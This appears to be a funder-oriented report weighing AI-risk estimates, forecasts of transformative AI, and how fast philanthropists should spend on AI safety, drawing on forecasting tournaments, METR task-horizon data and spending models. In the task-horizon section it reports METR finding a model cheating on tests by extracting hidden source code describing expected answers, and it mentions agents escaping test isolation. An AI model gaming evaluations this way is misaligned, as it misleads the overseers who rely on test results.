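The sample probably pushed the estimates up. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 direct invitations, about 20% of which led to a completed survey, and also recruited people who volunteered. Participants rated severity only for risks they claimed expertise in, and people often specialise in a problem because they think it is serious. The number of eligible experts ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, so the high figure for environmental harm comes from a small and probably worried group. Few of the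 272 participants had a record of accurate forecasting, only nine worked for leading AI companies, and 79% of those who gave a region worked in North America or Europe.

### Forecasting tournaments

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to test whether debate would bring specialists and skilled forecasters closer to agreement. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other threats. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and exchanged arguments across the two groups. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what others would answer.

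The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. The gap hardly narrowed after months of debate, even with prizes for persuasive explanations.

The institute later ran a smaller, more intensive debate, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But their medians for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years were close, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics seem to have been more doubtful that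 AI would transform the world quickly than that it could eventually do great harm.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four measures, and specialists about 25%. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

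These misses are a reason not to defer to superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but they are weaker evidence against their judgment on whether that progress ends in catastrophe. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave an 80% chance that the AI systems he describes would be possible by 2070. Their overall estimate was low because they doubted the later steps. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, including those unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who expected more existential risk were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at forecasting. The results therefore don't settle whose long-term estimates to trust.

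The tournament is also a useful check on the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's estimates. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths in the tournament but only one million in the Delphi study. Some of it is probably because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

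### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do, or by applying a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. They say neither is possible for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and they think putting a number on that judgement gives it more authority than it deserves.

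Skill at estimating small probabilities is very hard to test, so a good record on ordinary questions does not remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance. Even if she is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If none did, we would learn little about whether her estimates were ten times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments need reasons citizens can examine before restricting what people may do. They consider a risk estimate a poor reason if it depends on who was asked, and sometimes on how they were asked. They prefer policies that would do good across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

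The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still judge the risk implicitly when they act. Carlsmith writes that our actions "express 'bets'" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.2% of what the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, because a tenth of 2% is 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 2%.

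This reply is sound, and it shows that policymakers often need to know only whether the risk is above or below the point at which their decision would change. But it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The government's decision implies only an upper limit on its estimate of the risk, and not even that if it rejected the policy because it doubted the policy would work or thought it illegitimate. The reply also doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate.

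Funders can use the break-even point to see which decisions would still be right if the risk estimate were far off. If 5% is the best estimate but is ten times too high, the true chance is 0.5%, and the policy in the example is no longer worth adopting. A policy that removed the same share of the risk at a cost of 0.001% of the potential loss would break even at 0.01%, so it would still be well worth adopting.

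Cheap precautions usually pass this test, especially if they also prevent ordinary harm. Developers have good reason to isolate agents properly when testing them, report intrusions quickly and let outsiders examine dangerous models, since the failures of 2026 damaged real organisations. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also help against attackers who don't use AI. A funder can support any of these measures without deciding whether Carlsmith's estimate or the superforecasters' is closer to the truth.

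The case for a long halt to AI development depends much more on the risk estimate. A halt could delay medical advances and economic growth for everyone, so it might be clearly right if the chance of extinction is 10% and clearly wrong if it is 0.1%. An intermediate option is to agree in advance on the evidence that would justify a halt and build the means of enforcing one. This has far smaller downsides than stopping now, and it bases a later decision on what people have seen AI systems do instead of on a forecast made years earlier.

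A tenfold error that affects every estimate equally matters less for choosing between AI risks, because their ranking stays the same. But the errors may not be equal, since there is more evidence about some risks than others. Cybercrime has a long record of losses, whereas nobody has seen a misaligned system take power, and the Delphi experts disagreed more about risks without such a record. A slightly higher score is therefore not enough reason for a funder to shift money from one of these risks to the other.

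The choice between AI and a cause such as malaria is more sensitive to uncertainty about AI risk, because the evidence on malaria programmes is much firmer and a tenfold change in the AI estimate alone can reverse the ranking. How much this matters depends on what an extra dollar would change and how soon the danger might arrive.

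## How arrival dates change which work is urgent

A funder who expects transformative AI within three years has little reason to pay for a five-year doctorate in AI safety, while one who expects it in thirty years can pay for the doctorate and still hope to benefit from the graduate's own students. Serious forecasters give dates from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

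### What the forecasts predict

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027. It starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead published his own probabilities in August.

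The Forecasting Research Institute set a much harder test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and Metaculus runs two questions with different requirements. OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) describes that target as an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

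| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which passes a set of written, conversational and video-game tests | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", which must also control a robot that assembles a model car | Median of October 2032 |
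| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The last row needs care. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100, so the chance of having it by 2050 is roughly half that, or 40%. The institute also surveyed the panel in April and May. Forecasters in its earlier tournament had underestimated AI progress.

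Someone could accept both Halstead's dates and the panel's, because a company might prefer AI to its engineers in 2029 while good lawyers and teachers still outperform AI twenty years later. The AI Futures Project thinks such a long gap is unlikely, because AI that writes code can speed up AI research. In three quarters of his simulations, Halstead allowed no more than ten years between an Automated Coder and AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Much of the disagreement is about the length of this gap.

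The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but a funder has to allow for regulation or an agreed pause. A one-in-four chance that something like this delays the Automated Coder past January 2030 would lower Halstead's 60% to 45%.

### What changed in November 2026

METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

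This range matters a lot for planning. A milestone six years away at the old pace would be about four and a half years away at 1.3 times that pace, three years away at twice the pace, and two years away at three times the pace.

METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it as confidential information that could help competitors.

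The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but companies also spend on staff and experiments. Progress should slow when budgets level off if spending is the main driver, whereas if AI is the main driver, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

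Many people moved their forecasts earlier anyway. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting a 2027 intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. His view is an outlier, since according to Mother Jones even the small circle of people most worried about extinction generally expects such dangers in a few years rather than a few months. People in this circle also know one another well, so several of them changing their forecasts together is weaker evidence than several independent forecasts would be.

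In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting by expecting it then, and that many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

### What task horizons can and cannot add

Many of these forecasts draw on the 50% time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, and found that the time they needed strongly predicted whether an AI model would succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long such people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

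METR's data suggest that the horizon has been doubling about every four months. A working month is about 170 hours, or nearly four doublings from 12 hours, so a simple extrapolation puts a month-long horizon around May 2027. However, Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because growth is exponential, starting from either end of that range moves the date only to the summer of 2026 or the autumn of 2027.

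A bigger problem is that the tasks differ from most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small, biased sample of people. AI models can also cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) said that its estimate of Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

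On 20 November, METR updated its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that judgement lags behind. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of judgement to choose what to study next, and it is harder to train because nobody can quickly check the answers.

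Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, in which case the benchmark trend is a poor guide to the trend in real work.

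OpenAI's own figures look better if a lower success rate is acceptable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The October rate was higher than the 23% they had achieved in March on tasks half as long. An agent that fails two times in three can't replace a researcher, but it can still save one a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot.

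The AI Futures Project now relies less on task horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would require 20, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. On those guesses, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.2, the date would be about May 2029.

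A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gives a similar date. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views.

### Adding up the possible dates

A funder does not need to pick one date, and can instead add up a project's expected value over all of them:

expected value = Σ (probability of date × value of the project if AI arrives on that date)

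The following example uses invented numbers to compare a quick project, such as a test for a dangerous ability in existing models, with a slow one, such as a new research institute.

| AI arrives | Probability | Quick project's value | Slow project's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Later | 50% | 0.1 | 1 |

The quick project is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. The slow one is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.74. If the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% instead, the quick project is worth more, at 0.67 compared with 0.44 for the slow one.

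If the chance of arrival in 3 to 10 years stays at 30%, the quick project is better only when the chance of arrival within three years is above about 38%. Two funders who put that chance at 5% and 30% can therefore make the same choice, while funders at 35% and 45% should choose differently.

How urgent a project is depends on when it has to be finished, and that date varies between projects. Efforts to prevent a coup have to succeed before AI can replace soldiers, while rules for AI research inside companies may have to be in place before an Automated Coder exists. Retraining programmes for displaced workers could still be useful years after either milestone. A single forecast would give the wrong deadline for at least some of these projects.

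### What to do early and what to leave until later

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed how the value of work against existential risk depends on when people do it. He assumed that the work would take place over decades, and argued that some considerations favour starting early and others favour waiting.

The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People see a problem more clearly as it gets closer, so early work is more likely to address the wrong problem. A researcher in 2014 could not have tested safeguards on today's language models, because they did not exist. Karnofsky had the same worry about technical work before 2016.

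A research field is easier to redirect when it is young. A dozen researchers can drop a bad idea within months, but that becomes harder once departments, careers and laws have been built around it. Early work to improve skills and methods also benefits all later work.

Adding researchers to the field is often the strongest reason to start early. Suppose someone can either do a year of research now or spend the year finding and training two people who will start work in two years. If AI arrives in 18 months, the recruits will contribute nothing before then. If it arrives in three years, they will contribute two years of research between them, probably of lower quality at first. If it arrives in ten years, they will contribute 16 years of research.

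Some work also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage depends on the one before. A research programme with five year-long stages takes five years however many people join it, because nobody can design the fourth experiment before seeing the results of the third. To be useful, it has to start at least five years before its results are needed.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should put more effort into setting direction, improving themselves and growing the field over the decade to 2024, then do more research on specific risks. Someone who now expects transformative AI by 2029 should give most of their attention to direct work, while Ord's 2014 advice still largely applies to someone who expects it in 2050.

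### Research, policy, recruitment and emergencies

Technical research includes both quick and slow work. Better ways to isolate agents during tests could help within months by preventing another breach like those of 2026. Learning to give an AI system a reliable goal may take many stages of research, so that work is mostly useful if transformative AI arrives later. AI could shorten those stages by doing some of the research itself. But if it speeds up the development of more capable systems just as much, it won't help safety researchers finish before those systems arrive.

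Existing researchers can also change subject faster than new ones can train. OpenAI's recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, because the company hired people and existing researchers moved into this work. A funder who expects transformative AI soon might therefore get more from helping experienced engineers switch to safety than from recruiting undergraduates.

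How urgent policy work is depends on how quickly legislatures act as well as on when transformative AI arrives. A new regulator may need several years to get a budget, hire staff and write rules. A narrower law can take effect sooner. For example, METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's permission, and a law could give independent evaluators a right of access without creating a new agency. Drafting either kind of law in advance is useful because legislators often act quickly after a disaster and use whatever proposals are available.

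Berger and Oehlsen say there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome directly in Open Philanthropy's early years, so the organisation built the field by supporting academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom. By 2025 they wanted to build the field "on a deadline", alongside work on monitoring AI capabilities and developing safeguards. A six-month fellowship fits a short deadline far better than a doctorate. Training keeps some value if transformative AI arrives sooner than expected, provided the trainees do useful work while they learn.

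Emergency preparation is most useful if transformative AI arrives soon, since other defences will be unfinished. AI companies and governments could agree on whom to call when an agent escapes, and practise shutting down a data centre. Hospitals could rehearse working without their computer networks. Most of this is cheap and would also help in an ordinary cyberattack. But phone numbers change and trained staff leave, so a plan written in 2027 would be of little use in 2040 unless someone kept it up to date.

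No single funder has to cover every possible arrival date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty has even larger implications for the collective portfolio than for individual choices. If most other funders already fund quick projects, the next dollar may do more good in a slow one, even if the donor thinks transformative AI will probably arrive soon. Whether a funder should also spend its endowment faster is a separate decision.

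### Whether to act as if time is short

Some people argue that everyone should plan for early arrival, even if it is unlikely, because each person's work matters most then. If AI arrives in 2028, only the people already working on safety will have had time to contribute, so each of them will count for much more than if it arrives in 2045, when thousands of others will have joined them. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) urged staff at AI companies to reassess their projects and to switch immediately if they had a better opportunity to delay AI's self-improvement or limit the damage from it.

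The argument is sound as a claim about the values in the sum. Suppose the quick project in the earlier example is worth 3 instead of 1 if AI arrives within three years, because hardly anyone else is doing the work. With the original probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, its total rises from 0.40 to 0.80, just above the slow project's 0.74. A funder would then be right to choose the quick project, despite an 80% chance that AI will take longer than three years.

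But the higher value already accounts for the extra importance of early arrival. A funder who also raises the probability from 20% to 100%, to "act as if" time is short, counts it twice. The slow project's value would then fall from 0.74 to zero, even though the funder still believes AI will probably arrive late enough for the project to work.

The argument also fails if nobody can do much in the time available. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, most safety projects would achieve little in that case. If the quick project were worth only 0.1 when AI arrives early, its total would drop to 0.22. Work might then matter most if AI arrives in five or ten years, which would leave enough time to succeed but not so much that others will solve the problem anyway.

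This would also strengthen the case for work that changes the arrival dates, such as negotiating an agreement to slow development. But delay helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer, so a funder who pays for delay also needs to make sure someone is funding the slow projects.

Rushed work can also do harm. A badly drafted law might exempt the most dangerous systems or turn legislators against the whole subject, and a safety test that is too easy might persuade a company to release an unsafe model. If the quick project does damage worth 0.5, instead of good worth 0.1, when AI arrives after ten years, its total value falls from 0.40 to 0.10. People in a hurry seldom count this harm, because they don't picture living with their mistakes for decades.

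Mowshowitz expects transformative AI early, but he still thinks a plan is bad if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer, just as it is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow. This is a demanding standard for one project, and a slow project would always fail it. It works better for a whole organisation, which can put most of its staff on urgent work while keeping the skills, savings and reputation it would need in 2035.

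### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from people's use of those products. Factories did not gain much from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and reorganised work around them. Hospitals, courts and banks have similar reasons to adopt AI slowly, especially where errors are dangerous and someone has to prove that a system is safe.

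On this view, people will have time to notice and correct problems, and much of their future work will be supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience first, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They favour incident reporting, better evidence about how people use AI, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against attacks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies because they think such a restriction would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on those companies never failing.

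A funder who agreed might put a 90% chance on arrival after ten years and 5% on each of the earlier periods. In the example, the slow project would then be worth 0.94 and the quick one about 0.17. Lasting institutions and work on unemployment, discrimination and other harms that grow as more people use AI would together deserve most of the money.

Evidence from inside the AI companies gives this view some support. OpenAI and Google have skilled staff, early access to their own models and strong reasons to use them, yet their agents still often fail on real research. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks in METR's updated tests.

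However, slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not prevent fast progress in AI research. An AI company can give a new model to all its researchers on the day it finishes training, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. If AI then made research several times faster, the systems available to the rest of the world could improve much faster than electric motors did. Slow adoption would still delay many of the benefits and job losses, but it would not by itself delay the development of a dangerous system inside the company.

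Slow adoption of AI by industry gives little protection against attackers, because a criminal can use a new model without redesigning a factory or proving that the model is safe. So even a funder who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy has reason to treat some of the defences they recommend as urgent.

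## Whether to spend the money now or later

A funder that has decided how to divide its grants between quick and slow projects still has to decide how much of its endowment to spend each year. Money it keeps can earn a return and pay for more work later. In the meantime the work may become more expensive as other donors take the best opportunities, or cheaper as researchers learn what helps. AI could also transform the world before the funder has spent the money. Keeping a dollar for another year does more good than spending it now if

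(1 + return) × (1 − chance of being too late) ÷ (1 + rise in the cost of results) > 1

Suppose investments return 7% a year and the cost of achieving a given result rises 4% a year. If there is no risk of acting too late, waiting a year increases what the money can achieve by about 3%. If there is a 5% chance that during the year AI makes it too late for the money to help, waiting reduces the expected results by about 2%. But if learning lowers the cost by 4% a year, waiting increases the expected results by about 6%, even with the same risk.

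Investors have more than a century of data on returns, but nobody has comparable data on the cost of making AI safer. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which favours waiting, states that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell thinks many donors should invest their money for decades or even centuries before giving it away. He makes his case in an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*. At 7% a year, roughly the average return on US shares over the past century, money doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Later donors will also know more. A donor two centuries ago could not have known to buy bed nets against malaria. Trammell also thinks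 it would be a coincidence if money could do the most good right now.

Patient donors can gain because most people care little about what happens after their deaths. A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as buying it. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore gets the use of the land once the lease ends for about a tenth of the price.

The case for saving money to give later holds only if the fund survives wars, confiscation and trustees who change its purpose, the donor cares about future people as much as present ones, and those future people still have problems that money can solve. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, adds that poor people who receive cash today could invest it themselves and earn the same return. If they would rather spend it, a donor needs a good reason to overrule them. This objection is weaker against saving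 for AI safety, which would also benefit people who are not yet born.

Trammell's condition about timing matters most for AI. He advised patient donors not to spend on COVID-19, because most of its damage would occur within a few years, and to wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. An AI catastrophe that ended in extinction or a permanent dictatorship would have such effects. In comments on *Phil Trammell*, a forum post about his work, he guessed that a patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one typical, equally rich donor should start spending after about fifty years. Under most of the forecasts in the previous section, that would be too late for AI.

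Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a formula for the share of its money that a lone spender should use each year:

share to spend = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the return on investments, δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, as 80,000 Hours usually assumes, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to δ. The return r drops out because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also leaves the fund with more money to spend, and the two effects cancel.

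A yearly chance that the money becomes useless has the same effect as raising δ by that amount. If there is a 10% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes the money useless, a donor who would otherwise spend 1% a year should spend about 11%. The formula assumes that this chance stays constant, which it won't, but it shows why a change in AI timelines can matter more than a change in the stock market.

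Trammell also considers two funders of the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, while the patient one saves and takes over later. A funder that expects others to fund the cause well later therefore has more reason to spend now.

### Cook's model of spending on AI safety

Tristan Cook and a colleague built a model specifically for AI. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety. Each year it can buy research, buy influence over how companies develop AI, or save. Research includes skilled people as well as knowledge, and influence includes both personal contacts and laws. The funder tries to make this total as large as possible:

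U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

In this formula, p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence the funder has built up by then. The last term discounts later successes at a rate d, because another disaster might make the work pointless before AGI arrives. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so the earliest preparation achieves little, further preparation achieves a lot, and eventually there is little left to gain.

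Cook and Corlouer's model starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. They assumed that doubling a year's research spending would produce 23% more research, and that doubling spending on influence would produce 15% more influence. In the model, influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that.

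The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. At medium difficulty, the best schedule raised U by 39% compared with spending a constant 4% a year if the median date was 2030, and by 15% if it was 2040.

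The arrival date has the largest effect in the table. A harder problem can favour either faster or slower spending because the curve is S-shaped. If time is short, the funder has to spend quickly to get anywhere near the steep part of the curve, but if there is plenty of time, the funder can save until it has enough money to get there. A richer funder can reach the steep part sooner, so it should spend a larger share of its money. A higher discount rate favours earlier spending, while slower growth in the funder's capital favours slower spending.

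In a later simulation, Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain instead of using one best guess for each. The best fixed rate fell to 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on the exact figures in the table. The conclusion that 3% was too low is more secure.

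In October 2022, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, 18 years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years away, which is closer than the model's earliest scenario was in 2022. On timelines alone, a funder who trusts Metaculus and thinks the problem is of medium difficulty should raise annual spending from about 12% to 30% or more. One who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 should still spend at a rate between those in the table's last two columns.

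A funder does not need to change its spending plans after every new forecast. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared AI timelines with median dates of 2027 and 2039. If a funder went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, adjusting its spending to match would raise utility (U) by about 40%, judged by its new beliefs. Adjusting after the opposite change would raise it by about 20%. Adjusting for a change in confidence of less than ten percentage points would make almost no difference.

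Spending 30% a year is also hard to undo. With a 7% annual return, a fund that spends at this rate has about 6% of its original value left after ten years, while one that spends 12% a year has 55%. If transformative AI then turns out to be another decade away, the first fund will have little money left to prepare for it.

Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it leaves out research funded by others. If others fund a lot of it, they say, the funder's own spending schedule hardly matters. AI companies now employ many safety researchers, so this weakness is probably more serious than it was in 2022.

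### When the money comes from AI companies

The model also assumes that investment returns are unrelated to when AGI arrives. That is a poor assumption for donors who hold shares in AI companies. Rapid progress would make them much richer but leave them little time to use the money. If those shares crashed, the donors would have far less to give, perhaps just as the field gained extra years to use it.

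Suppose a donor owns AI shares now worth $100 million. The table gives invented figures for three years later, with the good done by a dollar spent today set at 1.

| What happens | Probability | Value of the shares | Good done by a dollar spent then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30% | $300 million | 0.5 |
| Slow progress | 40% | $120 million | 1 |
| Crash | 30% | $20 million | 1.5 |

A dollar does less good after fast AI progress because little time remains and other shareholders have also become rich. It does more good after a market crash because other donors have lost their money and good organisations are short of funds.

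On average the shares will be worth $144 million. If the donor keeps them and then spends everything, the total good done is 0.3 × 300 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 120 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 × 1.5 = 102. If the donor sells them today and buys bonds that will be worth $110 million whatever happens, the total is 110. Spending the $100 million today gives 100. Switching to bonds therefore does the most good, even though the donor expects to end up with $34 million less than by keeping the shares.

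This result depends heavily on how much a dollar can do after fast progress. If the figure is below about 0.2, the donor should spend everything today. If it is above about 0.64, the donor should keep the shares. The shares also act as a hedge, paying out most when money is most useful, only if the figure is above 1.5, the figure for a crash. It could be that high if AI systems become good enough to do safety research, because a donor could then turn money into research quickly by buying computing power, without training people first.

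Cook and Corlouer assumed, pessimistically, that doubling the money spent on research in the final months would produce only about 4% more research. They still found that a six-month warning, during which the funder could spend a tenth of its money, raised U by 36%. These figures suggest that a small emergency reserve is worth having but that making it large adds little. The figures are fragile, because the model raises spending to a different power before and after the warning, so counting the money in dollars instead of millions of dollars changes the comparison.

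Donors can sell a fixed part of their holdings each quarter, which limits their losses in a crash while keeping some of the gain from fast AI progress. But many can't sell freely until their company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the expected surge in giving depends mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. A grantmaker that relies on such donors should keep its reserves outside AI shares, because its future income already depends on their price.

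Concentrated wealth can disappear quickly. In their model, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the model's publication.

### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Berger, the CEO, hoped it would, but he was willing to put longer-term growth first by helping to start organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025, and was on course to almost triple its annual total. Its biosecurity grants also rose, from $65 million in 2025 to over $150 million in part of 2026.

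One reason was that Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity had come to expect transformative AI sooner. Another was the prospect of many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, and that early grants will help them use later donations well. This fits Trammell's account of two funders, in which one pays for the early work because the other will pay later. It also fits the plans of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who have supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they were approaching a "spend-down rate", at which a fund shrinks instead of lasting for ever.

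The organisation shortened its investigations to move faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Most of the organisation's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It also encourages existing grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and higher salaries.

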